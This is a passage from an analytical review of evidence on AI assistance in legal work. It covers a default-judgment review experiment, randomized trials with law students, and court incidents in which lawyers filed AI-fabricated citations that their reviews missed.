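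The chain-of-title row shows that accuracy is a poor measure of missed defects. Students with the assistant made the correct decision in 93% of reviews, but they caught only three of the six defects. They also rejected 11 sound items, for a total of 14 errors in 204 reviews. Someone who approved all 204 without checking any would have missed all six defects and still scored 97%. Students without the assistant also caught three defects, and their accuracy was lower only because they rejected 22 sound items.

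With so few defects, the true catch rate for chain of title could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. But a miss is serious, because a company without a documented chain of title may be suing for a debt it doesn't own.

The same pattern holds for the whole experiment. Across all seven requirements, total errors fell from about 167 without the assistant to 91 with it. Of the 76 errors avoided, 68 were needless rejections and 8 were missed defects. Approving everything would have produced 89 errors, slightly fewer than students made with the assistant, but it would have missed all 89 defects. Students with the assistant caught 75 of them, a recall of 84%, and students without it caught 67, or 75%.

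Six of the eight additional defects that students caught with the assistant involved one requirement, that the amount requested match the complaint. Accuracy on that requirement rose by only about a percentage point because students also rejected more sound requests. Worledge and colleagues list it among the requirements where one or two cases account for the change in recall, but an increase from 61% to 94% of 18 defects is six cases. This increase is the strongest sign in the results that the assistant helped students find defects.

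Recall on the debtor's address fell from 68% to 63%, a difference of one defect in 19. An earlier draft of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, shows how unstable such differences are. In the draft, students with the assistant caught one fewer defect in the charge-off balance than students without it, but in the later version they caught one more. The draft also reports 217 reviews per group instead of 204, an audit of 100 cases, and an accuracy gain of 4.9 points, so accounts of the experiment may use either set of figures.

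Avoiding needless rejections still helps a court. *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (Schwartz, 2026), a newspaper column by a California judge, describes courts reviewing the same default package two or three times while the plaintiff waits. But missing a defect is worse than rejecting a package needlessly, because it can lead to wage garnishment for someone who never appeared in court.

### When the assistant was wrong

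The assistant's recommendations were wrong on roughly 106 of the 1,428 items, or about 7%. Worledge and colleagues say that students caught most of these mistakes. To measure over-reliance, they counted the wrong recommendations that students accepted on items that students without the assistant had judged correctly. They found only a few such cases for each requirement, but these occurred across requirements.

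Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues accepted most wrong answers even when they had links. The law students had more to work with: training, a checklist and the whole file, often with the relevant passage in front of them.

The students sometimes overruled the assistant's recommendations. If they corrected more than half of its roughly 106 mistakes, they accepted at most 52, and the rest of their 91 errors came from overruling correct recommendations. Their accuracy was about 94%, compared with 93% for the assistant alone, although that difference could be due to chance.

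Worledge and colleagues count wrong "Satisfied" and wrong "Not Satisfied" recommendations together, although only a wrong "Satisfied" can hide a defect. They also don't report the assistant's own recall. The results therefore don't show how many defects the assistant approved, or how many of those the students found anyway.

### How far the results apply

No group saw the recommendations without the citations, so the experiment can't show whether the citations caused the improvement. Students who blindly copied every recommendation would have avoided about 61 errors, four-fifths of the improvement that students with the assistant achieved. The researchers report no data on how often students opened the highlighted pages. Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of links, but they used trivia questions, so the effect in legal work might be larger or smaller.

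Students without the assistant set a high baseline, catching 8 of 11 disqualifying defects. Those with it caught 9. The court had caught none of the six in its sample. The samples differ, but much of the gap between the court and the students evidently has nothing to do with AI. The students had a checklist, up to ten minutes per case, and recent training with examples of bad requests. They may also have expected to find defects because they were in a study. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the assistant might improve recall more in a court, where staff working without it have less time to look for defects.

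Court staff might use the assistant differently from the students, who were new to the task. Some staff have months of experience and have reviewed hundreds of cases, so they may recognise a suspicious file sooner. They may also become too trusting or too sceptical of the assistant over time, but a four-hour experiment, including training, can't show which.

The results also depend on what the citations refer to. Everything the students needed to check was in one file, and most questions concerned a date, an amount or an address. Precedents are harder to check, partly because the answer may omit a contrary case. Fok and Weld discuss a similar problem in a version of the maze with three exits, where the AI identifies one as the closest. They expect that showing the path to that exit would help little, because the person would still have to work out the paths to the other two. Similarly, a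 quotation from one favourable case does not show that the case is the best authority or that no later case contradicts it.

Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court on real default requests. In August 2026, Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* reported that the team had up to three years of new funding and was piloting and evaluating the Default Assistant. *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice*, a page by the project's funder, Stanford Impact Labs, also describes a pilot in which staff attorneys still make the decisions. Neither gives any results, so there is still no evidence on whether court staff who use the tool reject more of the requests they should reject.

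A field study could also reveal errors that the experiment was too small to detect. Schwartz warns that a mistake in a tool used across a court can recur far more consistently than one judge's mistake. For example, if the assistant regularly misreads one debt buyer's standard form, staff may see the same wrong recommendation hundreds of times.

The court is separately testing Learned Hand, a tool that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings for about half a dozen civil judges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). Judges must review and edit a draft before they adopt it. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objected that a draft written before the judge has taken a position could strongly influence the position the judge takes.

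## Trials with law students: when in the work the AI is used, and what errors survive

Hochman's objection is about the order of work. Three randomised trials with law students provide some evidence on when a person should use AI and which errors remain in the finished work. Professional reviewers did not approve or reject citations in any of the trials, so the trials provide little direct evidence on citation checks.

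### Inventions that students left in their work

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, then tested two newer tools with other colleagues. Vincent AI searches a legal database and writes from what it finds. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, works through a problem at length before it answers.

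*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial held in October 2024 with 127 law students from Minnesota and Michigan. After some training in the tools, each student did two assignments with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI. The six assignments included a client email, a legal memo, a motion and a non-disclosure agreement. The graders did not know which tool a student had used.

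Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports 11 hallucinations in students' finished work when they used o1-preview, 3 when they used Vincent and 4 when they used no AI. Law360 describes these as made-up facts, so they may not all be fabricated citations.

If every student finished all six assignments, each count comes from 254 pieces of work, and at most 4.3% of the o1-preview assignments contained an invention, compared with 1.2% for Vincent and 1.6% without AI. Counts this small are uncertain. If o1-preview made no difference, a split between o1-preview and no AI at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time, assuming the inventions were independent.

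The difference between 3 and 4 is not meaningful. Yet *Ready for Primetime*, a page by vLex, which sells Vincent, claims that the tool "hallucinates even less than human researchers". The trial did not measure Vincent alone, because the students could correct its output before handing in their work.

The counts therefore depend on both how much each tool invented and how much of that the students removed. To calculate the students' recall, we would also need to know the errors in the tools' original answers. Students may have handed in fewer inventions with Vincent because it made fewer, because its sources made them easier to catch, or both.

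Each tool improved the quality of four of the six assignments. J.J. Prescott, a co-author, told the Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) that "by and large you’re not any worse off using AI as a tool", and that may be true of the overall grades. But the o1-preview users may well have been worse off in terms of invented cases, and one invented case can be enough for a sanction.

With Vincent, students wrote more clearly and organised their work better, but their accuracy scores hardly rose on any assignment and fell on one. Neither tool consistently improved accuracy. A supervisor reviewing this work would therefore have had less reason to treat polished writing as a sign of careful research.

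These tools are now two years old, which is a long time for AI products. In their March 2025 working paper, the researchers noted that vendors were already combining database search with reasoning models. The counts cover only what students left in their work in 2024, so they don't measure how much today's tools invent.

### Using AI at the start of a project

The next trial, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues, 2026), tested whether students who use AI early in a project reason less well later, when they no longer have it. The researchers predicted that they would, because a student who has AI summarize the sources might write a good memo without learning the law well enough to apply it. They registered this prediction before seeing any results.

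About 100 second- and third-year students at Minnesota took part in autumn 2025, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time. The subject was servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that continue to bind a movable object's later owners. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, an article by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper, sets out the four tasks:

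| Task | Time limit | What students could consult | Who used Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo stating the legal rule | 75 minutes | Five supplied sources | The AI group |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions | 10 minutes | Nothing | Nobody |
| Write a memo applying the rule to a client's case | 60 minutes | Their own first memo | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Their own second memo | Everyone |

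Schwarcz, who also co-authored this trial, explains in an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students in the AI group had to upload the sources and ask Gemini to synthesise them. They then had to read the sources themselves, check the answer against them and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear. He wanted to imitate how a junior lawyer should use a research tool such as Westlaw's or Lexis's.

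The AI group finished the first memo faster, and its memos were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. On the multiple-choice questions, early AI use did no measurable harm. On the third task, where nobody had AI, the students who had used it earlier wrote better memos than the control group, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

When the researchers took the first memo's score into account, the AI group's advantage on the third task disappeared. Schwarcz thinks this clearly shows that AI helped students understand the rule, and that this understanding helped them apply it.

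But the students could also see their first memos during the third task. A student with a better memo could have copied a better statement of the rule from it without understanding the rule any better, and some of the memo's wording may have come from Gemini. Adjusting for the memo's score can't separate copying from better understanding, because the score would be higher in both cases. The closed-book questions are a better test of what students had learned. They suggest that early AI use did no harm, but not that it helped, and six questions are too few to detect small differences.

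A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) raised a different objection, that 75 minutes was too short for the control group to absorb the sources properly. Schwarcz replied that the packet was only 12 pages and under 5,000 words, that the researchers had tested the time limit beforehand, and that the control group took 69.46 minutes on average.

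Students had at most 75 minutes, so an average that close to the limit suggests that many used nearly all of it. Reading the packet once at 200 words a minute takes about 25 minutes, which leaves about 50 to work out the rule and write a memo of around 750 words. Schwarcz accepts that some students would have done better with more time, but points out that lawyers work to deadlines too. The trial is therefore better evidence about hurried work than about what AI adds for someone who can read without a deadline.

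The favourable result also came from an easy checking task because, as in the default-judgment experiment, the students had every relevant source and did not have to search for a missing authority.

### Using AI for a last revision

In the fourth task, everyone had 20 minutes to improve the second memo with Gemini. Students who had written weak memos tended to improve them, but many who had written strong ones made them worse. Bednar and colleagues describe the decline in the strong memos as "a modest deterioration".

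Schwarcz suspects that the students were tired and deferred to the AI too much. By then they had been working for more than two hours, with money at stake, and had little time left. He thinks Gemini made small changes that left sentences vaguer or more repetitive, and that the students didn't notice. A writer who knows what a sentence should mean can easily read that meaning into a version that no longer expresses it. He calls this explanation speculation.

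The study can't show whether fatigue or Gemini caused the damage, because every student revised at the end of the session, under the same time limit and with AI. The researchers would have needed some students to revise when fresh to test the effect of fatigue, and some to revise without AI to test the effect of Gemini.

Without such a comparison, chance in the grading could also explain part of the pattern. A memo's grade depends partly on its quality and partly on luck, such as which points a grader happens to notice. The memos with the highest grades have, on average, had good luck. Suppose two gradings of the same memos have a correlation of 0.8. We would then expect a memo that scores 10 points above average the first time to score about 8 points above average the second time, even if nobody had changed a word. Weak memos would appear to improve for the same reason. Because of this effect,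 called regression to the mean, the real damage from the AI revisions may have been smaller than the change in scores, though the effect does not show that the revisions were harmless.

The model's limitations may matter less than they did in older studies. Schwarcz says that GPT-4 also helped weaker students and hurt stronger ones, but that Vincent and o1-preview helped the stronger students too. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro was newer than any of these, he suspects that something about revising under time pressure hurt the stronger students in this trial.

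A late revision can change a sentence after someone has checked its citation. Suppose a memo correctly says that a court "suggested" a limit on a rule, and an AI edit changes this to "held". The case still exists and the citation looks the same, but it no longer supports the sentence. Bednar and colleagues did not count errors of this kind, but the loss of precision that Schwarcz describes could produce them.

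### Highlighting the source or summarising it

In the third and oldest trial, *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) collected their data between January and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They tested a Thomson Reuters tool that writes a one-sentence summary of a complaint. Two of the authors worked for the company. The tool can also shade the complaint's words in blue, with darker shades for words that influenced the summary more.

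The 206 participants came from nine American law schools. The researchers randomly gave them the summary, the highlighting, both or neither. Each student read three complaints (about race discrimination at work, a property company and debt collection) and answered 20 multiple-choice questions about them. The questions covered details such as the state where a company was organised. Students could look at the complaint throughout and had no time limit.

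Students with only the highlighting took 941 seconds on average, about 30% less than the 1,338 seconds for students without AI. The summary alone saved no time. Students with both were faster than those without AI but slower than those with highlighting alone, although the evidence for that last difference is weak (p < 0.1).

Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. The test for equal accuracy only ruled out differences larger than half a standard deviation, which was about 7 percentage points, or between one and two questions out of 20. The students with highlighting might therefore have been slightly less accurate without the trial detecting it. They put as much effort into their written explanations as the other students and were as likely to scroll to the end of a complaint.

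The researchers leave open why the highlighting saved time. The results don't support the simplest explanation, that it pointed students to the answers, because students with highlighting did no better than others on questions whose answers were highlighted. In a companion study with the same participants, highlighting also didn't change the share of time they spent on each part of a complaint. The researchers found no signs that it made students overconfident, although they asked only about a third of the students.

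One plausible reason is that students have to look at the complaint itself to use the blue highlighting, so they see the original wording. They can accept a summary without looking at the complaint, and checking the summary against it takes time.

However, the trial was not a fair test of summaries in general. A one-sentence summary has no room for details such as the state in which a company was organised, so the students had to search the complaint anyway. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that summaries might be more useful for finding relevant precedents, where a lawyer has to sort through many cases quickly.

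The trial also couldn't show whether either kind of help makes people miss AI errors, because the researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had judged good enough to publish. Only 58 of the 100 complaints they received met that standard. With a bad summary, highlighting based on the same model might have drawn attention to the wrong passages.

An earlier study of the same tool, which Nielsen and colleagues describe, came closer to professional review. Two legally trained employees checked AI summaries for correctness and writing quality. The tool's highlighting cut their average time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint. A different method, which highlighted words that also appeared in the summary, saved no time. This matters for citation tools because a passage that shares words with a claim doesn't necessarily support it. But the study involved only two people and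 didn't measure how many errors they missed. The highlighting also made them trust the summaries more, which was not always warranted. In a blind rating from the same study, attorneys judged 75% of the tool's summaries fit to publish, compared with 88% of those written by people.

### Fatigue, deadlines and knowing the sources

Bednar and colleagues advise lawyers not to rely on AI when they are tired or close to a deadline. They also recommend using it for narrow parts of a project, and only where the lawyer can assess and explain its reasoning, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. This advice is sensible, but their trial did not vary how tired the students were or how long they had for the revision. It does provide good evidence that using AI early can help, because they randomly assigned students to do so or not.

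Nielsen and colleagues expect highlighting to improve accuracy when time is short. Their students could search until they found an answer, so the benefit appeared as time saved. Under a strict limit, students without highlighting might run out of time before finding one. In a pilot with time limits, the speed differences persisted, but the researchers report no accuracy results from it. If they are right, a tool that directs reviewers to the source text would be most useful just before a filing deadline, when a last AI rewrite may be most dangerous.

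The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers need to know the law beforehand. Midwest Frontier AI advises lawyers not to learn anything new from AI output they are reviewing, because fluent text can persuade them of things that are false. Yet the students in the Gemini trial learned unfamiliar law with AI and did well afterwards. They had the sources and were instructed to check them, which may explain why they did well. The researchers can't tell how closely the students followed those instructions, because they did not record how long the students spent reading.

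Knowing the material did not stop everyone from accepting a bad revision. By the fourth task, the students with the strongest memos presumably understood the law better than most, and they had just written the text themselves. If Gemini did make their work worse, they accepted its changes anyway. A reviewer who knows a case well would probably notice an obvious misstatement of it, but a small change in wording is easier to miss, particularly for someone who remembers what the sentence used to say.

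Legal training and motivation seem to matter. Nielsen and colleagues first tried their task on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Even with bonuses for good performance, the workers got many answers wrong, finished very quickly and barely scrolled through the complaints. The law students received a flat $20 and still took the time to find the answers. This is another reason to be cautious about applying results from paid online participants to lawyers.

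Practising lawyers may not do better than students. Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to get more out of AI, because judging other people's work is a large part of their job, but he has not been able to test this. He estimates that a trial would need at least 100 participants, and he cannot afford to pay that many lawyers for three hours each.

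## Sullivan and Cromwell, 2026: a citation review that missed the errors

The students in these trials checked their own work, but a large law firm can also have someone else review the citations before a document goes to court. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, had to explain to a bankruptcy judge why a filing full of wrong citations had got past both its AI policy and its citation review.

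### The motion and the apology

The firm represented three liquidators whom a British Virgin Islands court had put in charge of 30 companies linked to the Prince Group. American prosecutors accuse the group's chairman, Chen Zhi, of running forced-labour scam compounds in Cambodia. On 9 April the firm filed an emergency motion in New York, asking the court there to protect the companies' American assets and let the liquidators gather evidence while it decided whether to recognise the foreign case.

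The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, which represented opponents of the motion, found the errors. According to the British legal news site Legal Cheek, the firm told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

The fullest account of what went wrong is Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), a letter to Chief Judge Martin Glenn dated Saturday 18 April. Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring practice, wrote that he learned of the problem on Thursday evening, a week after the filing. He apologised, took responsibility and attached a list of corrections (Schedule A).

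Dietderich described two failures. Whoever used AI to prepare the motion did not follow the firm's AI policy, which requires lawyers to check everything an AI tool gives them. The citation review under the firm's general rules, which apply whether or not AI was used, missed both the AI's wrong citations and other errors that seemed to come at least partly from people.

### What Schedule A corrects

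Schedule A has 42 entries. Half correct the emergency motion, and half correct other documents the firm had filed in the case. Each entry covers one paragraph or footnote and may fix several things, so there were more than 42 errors. The table counts each entry once, by its most serious apparent change, though a few could fit in more than one row.

| What the firm corrected | Emergency motion | Other filings |
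|---|---|---|
| Quoted words, or a description of what a source says | 7 | 5 |
| A volume, page, paragraph, section or docket number | 8 | 12 |
| A report's title, or the legal rule cited as authority | 0 | 2 |
| Other details of a citation or of the text | 6 | 2 |

One of the most serious errors concerned section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code. The motion asked for some orders *ex parte*, meaning before the other side had been heard. It stated that the section expressly permitted this and put the words "on an ex parte basis" in quotation marks. The opponents objected that this was not in the Code, as Glenn recorded in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*. The firm's correction appears to delete the whole claim. A reviewer could have found the error by reading that one section.

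The motion also cited *In re Soundview Elite*, a real bankruptcy decision, with the wrong volume, pages and year. It seems to have quoted a sentence from the decision about irreparable harm, too. The correction replaces the quotation with a paraphrase, which suggests that the court never wrote the sentence. In a third case, *Team Systems*, the firm replaced one quotation with another. The original quoted the court as saying that the defendants' conduct "obscured the disposition of estate assets". In the corrected version, the court found "cause for concern" that assets might be moved or concealed. Both versions support roughly the same argument, so a reviewer who only asked whether the original sounded right would have had little reason to doubt it.

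The firm also corrected a misgrounded citation to a decision in the *Three Arrows* bankruptcy. The motion had cited the decision as granting discovery, the process of obtaining evidence from others. In its correction, the firm wrote that the court had found that a subpoena was properly served.

Some corrections replace or remove authorities that an AI tool appears to have invented, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. Schedule A does not identify which errors came from AI, so readers cannot tell from it how many of the 21 motion entries were human errors. It also does not identify the case that Boies Schiller said did not exist.

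Most of the visible corrections involve real sources, so a reviewer who only looked up each case name would probably have caught the nonexistent case and missed most of the rest.

The firm said it did not believe that AI had caused any of the errors in the other filings. Many were wrong paragraph numbers in sworn declarations, which can easily happen when lawyers add or delete paragraphs in a document that other documents cite. One declaration attributed a 14-day delay in court orders to section 1517(d) of the Bankruptcy Code instead of Bankruptcy Rule 6004(h). If the firm is right, people can produce misgrounded citations without AI.

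One of these errors is harder to explain as a slip. A declaration cited a United Nations report and an Amnesty International report by their correct main titles but gave each a wrong subtitle. The wrong subtitle for the Amnesty report, for example, referred to "Forced Online Scam Labour in Cambodia". A person might have copied this from an early announcement or written it from memory. A language model asked to complete a reference could also produce it, and Schedule A does not explain why the firm ruled that out.

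### How much the review could have caught

Schedule A lists only the errors that survived the review. The reviewers may have removed others, so we cannot calculate their recall.

The review's recall was almost certainly low, though. If it had caught the problems in 80% of the flawed paragraphs, the 21 flawed paragraphs and footnotes left in the motion would mean that the original draft had about 105. Neither Schedule A nor Glenn's opinion cites a paragraph of the motion numbered above 60, so the draft seems to have had far fewer than 105 paragraphs in total. Even a recall of 50% would mean that the draft had 42 flawed paragraphs and footnotes, or errors in most of the motion.

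The errors were not especially hard to find once the firm's lawyers looked for them. Dietderich learned of them on Thursday evening, and by Saturday afternoon the firm had corrected the motion, re-read its other filings in the case and listed 42 corrections. The second search had advantages over the original review because the lawyers knew there were errors, they had Boies Schiller's examples, and the firm's reputation was at stake. In visual search experiments, people find more targets when targets are common, and the same may have been true here.

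Boies Schiller also had a good reason to look for wrong citations, because each one weakened the motion it wanted to defeat. A reviewer at Sullivan and Cromwell who found one would have created more work for colleagues on an urgent filing.

Skill alone probably doesn't explain why Boies Schiller did better. The legal journalist David Lat points out in *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?* that Boies Schiller filed AI errors of its own in 2025 and later missed AI errors in a filing by a firm on its side in another case. People may check more carefully when they want to find a mistake, which would help explain why the firm caught an opponent's errors but missed an ally's. Two incidents are weak evidence for this, though, because the filings differed in many ways.

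### Were the rules simply not followed?

Dietderich said the firm's protocols "were not followed here". That explains the first failure well. The firm's manual says that lawyers must independently check all answers and case citations from an AI program. Someone who had done so would have read section 1519 and looked for the quoted sentence in *Soundview*.

It explains the second failure less well, because a firm has a separate citation review partly to catch the mistakes of people who break the first rule. The review might have failed because the reviewer ignored instructions to open the sources or had no such instructions. Dietderich's wording doesn't make clear whether anyone reviewed the faulty passages. Someone could also have added AI text after the reviewer approved an earlier draft.

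The firm was apologising to a judge who could punish it, so it had a reason to present the problem as individuals breaking good rules, which looks better than a review process that doesn't work. That doesn't make the explanation false, and Dietderich conceded that the firm was considering whether its training and review needed improvement.

An alternative explanation is that the citation review was not designed to find errors like these. When lawyers did their own research, anyone who quoted a case had usually opened it, so a reviewer could reasonably concentrate on page numbers and citation format, and trust that the case existed and was about the right subject. That trust is unsafe with AI, which can produce a quotation and a page number for a case that nobody on the team has read.

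Schedule A gives some support to this explanation, since it contains quotations that seem invented, not just miscopied. But the review also missed wrong page numbers, wrong years and small misquotations. Lawyers made these mistakes long before AI, and citation reviews are ordinarily meant to catch them. Dietderich wrote that the review had also missed apparently manual errors in the same motion. If the review had been bad only at catching AI errors, the motion should have contained few human errors.

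A more plausible alternative is that the firm could not tell whether its checks had taken place. Sullivan & Cromwell required lawyers to complete two training modules before they could use AI tools, and it tracked and verified completion. Dietderich described no similar record for the checks, such as a list of citations showing who had opened each source. Without one, a partner about to file a motion cannot tell whether the reviewers found no errors or nobody checked. The firm may have kept such records, but a letter about its safeguards would have been an obvious place to mention them.

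On this reading, both explanations are partly right, because someone broke the rules and the process did not catch it before the motion was filed. Disciplining that person would still leave the firm exposed to the next lawyer who skips a check.

### What the public record leaves out

To decide between these explanations, we would need facts that are not in the letter: who reviewed the motion's citations, how long they had, what they had been told to do, whether they opened the sources, and whether they had been warned that AI had written parts of the draft.

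It doesn't identify the person who used AI either. Lat blames an associate, a more junior lawyer, but this is a guess based on the assumption that a partner as senior as Dietderich would not do the research himself. According to Legal Cheek, the firm has not disclosed who was responsible or whether it disciplined anyone. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to comment.

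We also don't know which AI tool produced the errors. Sources told the Financial Times that the firm has a company licence for ChatGPT, according to Futurism's *Prestigious Wall Street Law Firm Humiliated When Its AI Use Is Discovered*, but this doesn't show that anyone used ChatGPT for the motion. The choice of tool matters because the firm requires lawyers to complete training before they can use its own AI tools. If the lawyer used one of these, they should already have been taught to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the warning didn't change what they did. But a lawyer using a private account might never have seen the warning.

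The reviewers may have been under time pressure, but this is unproven. The firm filed an emergency motion one week before a hearing in the British Virgin Islands that might have ended the liquidators' authority. But the liquidators had been in office since January, and the opponents argued that waiting so long to file showed there was no urgency. The firm's lawyers replied that the liquidators had been waiting for licences to handle sanctioned property. This dispute doesn't establish how much time the reviewers had.

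Despite the errors, Glenn granted the clients' corrected motion on 23 April, the day after a hearing. He cited *Soundview* himself, with the corrected volume and year. On 11 June he also recognised the foreign case, in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion Recognizing the BVI Proceedings as Foreign Main Proceedings*. Sullivan & Cromwell still represented the liquidators. Neither opinion discusses the AI errors, imposes a sanction or reports what the firm's internal review found.

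### Two other failures at large firms

In the copyright lawsuit *Concord v. Anthropic*, Anthropic's lawyers reportedly used the company's AI model, Claude, in 2025 to format a citation to a real article. Claude gave the article a wrong title and wrong authors, and a manual citation check missed the errors. A person had found the article, and the task given to Claude looked clerical. A reviewer who confirms that a source exists, or that it supports the argument, can still overlook a wrong title. Catching such errors requires comparing each part of the reference with the article's first page.

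Failure to follow the rules explains this case less well than the New York one, because someone apparently did check the citations. The case also shows why telling reviewers which passages AI wrote may not help much. A lawyer who used AI only to tidy a footnote might not think to mention it.

The Jackson Hospital bankruptcy in Alabama raises the separate question of what a firm does after it learns of an error. According to an account in the National Law Review, a lawyer at one of the largest American firms filed several documents that invented quotations and misrepresented decisions. The court noticed that her sources did not support her claims and denied her motion. She then asked the court to reconsider, in a filing that contained more false citations.

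A judge had just said that her citations were unsound, so nobody at the firm could assume that those in the new motion were sound. Either no colleague checked them against the sources, or the check failed as well. She withdrew the motion at the hearing. The court later revoked her permission to appear in the case, and the firm paid more than $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees. The firm reportedly changed its procedures afterwards.

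Sullivan & Cromwell, by contrast, re-read all of its filings in the case once it knew about the errors, and reported even the minor mistakes it found. Its lawyers could do that in two days because the case was only nine days old. In a case with years of filings, a full re-review would take far more work, and a firm might be tempted to correct only the errors its opponent had found.

### What a firm policy can do

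The National Law Review article advises clients to ask their lawyers whether the firm has a written AI policy, what training its lawyers have had, and how it verifies AI research. Sullivan & Cromwell could have answered all three questions well when it filed the motion, because it had a written policy, compulsory training and a citation review. To find out whether anyone had checked this particular motion, a client would have had to ask for a record of the check.

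The incident does not show that such policies are useless. The firm files many documents, and we don't know how many AI errors its training and reviews have prevented. We hear about a policy mainly when it fails. A fair test would compare similar firms with and without such a policy, or measure how often reviewers catch planted errors before and after a firm adopts the policy.

Still, better warnings alone would probably not solve the problem. Sullivan & Cromwell's training already covered invented cases, inaccurate quotations and the penalties that other lawyers had received. A lawyer who knows all this can still believe that her draft is fine, particularly if she expects a colleague to check the citations later. The colleague may assume that she has read the cases. Each then has a reason to do less, and a second review can add little protection unless the second reader checks the sources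 instead of trusting the first lawyer.

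## Lawyers and judges who signed drafts they had not checked

Sullivan & Cromwell did not say publicly what its reviewers had assumed about each other's work. The record is fuller in a Kansas patent case, where five lawyers signed a brief with false citations. The judge ordered each of them to explain, under penalty of perjury, what he had done before signing.

### Five signatures and no citation check

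Lexos Media sued the online retailer Overstock over patents on changing the look of a cursor on a website. Lexos's technical expert had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image", so Overstock asked the court to exclude his testimony. Sandeep Seth, a Texas lawyer with more than thirty years of experience and a two-person office, wrote most of the brief opposing that request.

In a declaration filed with Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026), Seth says he asked ChatGPT for case law twice. He first asked for an argument that the court should not strike the expert's report. He then told the program to act as a judge and write an order denying Overstock's request, because he thought this would produce the most relevant cases. Fixing the outcome in advance probably made the program more likely to produce authorities that fitted it, whether or not they existed.

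Seth pasted the results into his drafts and meant to check them later. He never did, and he isn't sure why, though he may have thought he already had. His mother and aunt were both dying in hospital at the time.

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), Judge Julie Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas reviewed errors in a brief's use of eleven cases. Only one, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist. Its docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson had handled. A second case was real, but the brief gave the wrong court and volume. The other nine were also real, but the brief contained invented or misattributed quotations from them, or cited holdings that did not support its argument. The brief quoted one of them, *Liquid Dynamics*, as saying that courts should not exclude an expert simply for using an incorrect definition, but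 the appeals court in that case had upheld the exclusion of an expert's opinion partly for that reason.

A reviewer who searched for the case names would therefore have found one problem out of eleven. None of the signers did even that.

| Lawyer | Role | What he did before filing | What he relied on | Sanction beyond public admonishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Main author | Added ChatGPT's authorities | His own plan to check them later | $5,000 fine, removal from the case, report to state disciplinary authorities, certificate of new procedures |
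| Christopher Joe | Lead lawyer | Did not read the brief | Seth, and his own firm's ban on AI | $3,000 fine, certificate of new procedures |
| Kenneth Kula | Senior counsel, working on another motion | Did not read the brief | Seth, and the same ban | $3,000 fine |
| David Cooper | Local counsel | Read the brief but checked no citations | Seth and Doell | $1,000 fine |
| Michael Doell | Associate | Added exhibit numbers and fixed typing errors | Seth's seniority and experience | None |

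Robinson held that all five had violated Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry in the circumstances and that its legal arguments rest on existing law. A lawyer can't delegate this duty. The test is objective, so it was no defence that four of the five didn't know about ChatGPT and that none of them meant to mislead the court.

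Cooper's account best shows how a reviewer misses errors. He received the drafts on the day they were due and read them from beginning to end. No quotation or citation looked wrong to him, so he looked none of them up. With an earlier filing in the same case, he had noticed an incomplete citation, found the original decision and corrected it. Checking only what looks wrong works for a missing page number, but ChatGPT's citations were complete and its quotations sounded like a judge's writing.

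Doell had less freedom to check. He was the most junior lawyer on the case, and nobody had asked him to review the law in a draft by a colleague with three decades of patent experience. Robinson called his position untenable but still found that he had broken the rule, because he would have caught the errors if he had looked up the cases before signing.

Cooper read every page and Kula and Joe read nothing, but none of them caught an error, so the fines don't measure how much protection each lawyer's review gave. Robinson gave weight to Cooper's acceptance that he had a duty to check, his firm's new rules, and his promise not to sponsor out-of-state lawyers in new cases for a year. She criticised Kula and Joe for accepting no responsibility and pointed out that they could have avoided the risk by not signing. Five names on a brief can suggest to a judge, or to the lawyers themselves, that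 several people have checked it.

Robinson was unimpressed by bans on AI. Joe's firm had one, but he did not explain how the firm enforced it, and it did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere. Seth promised never to use AI to find cases again. Robinson replied that his violation was using a tool he did not understand and failing to check the results, and that his promise addressed neither. She ordered both men to file written procedures for ensuring that their firms' citations were accurate.

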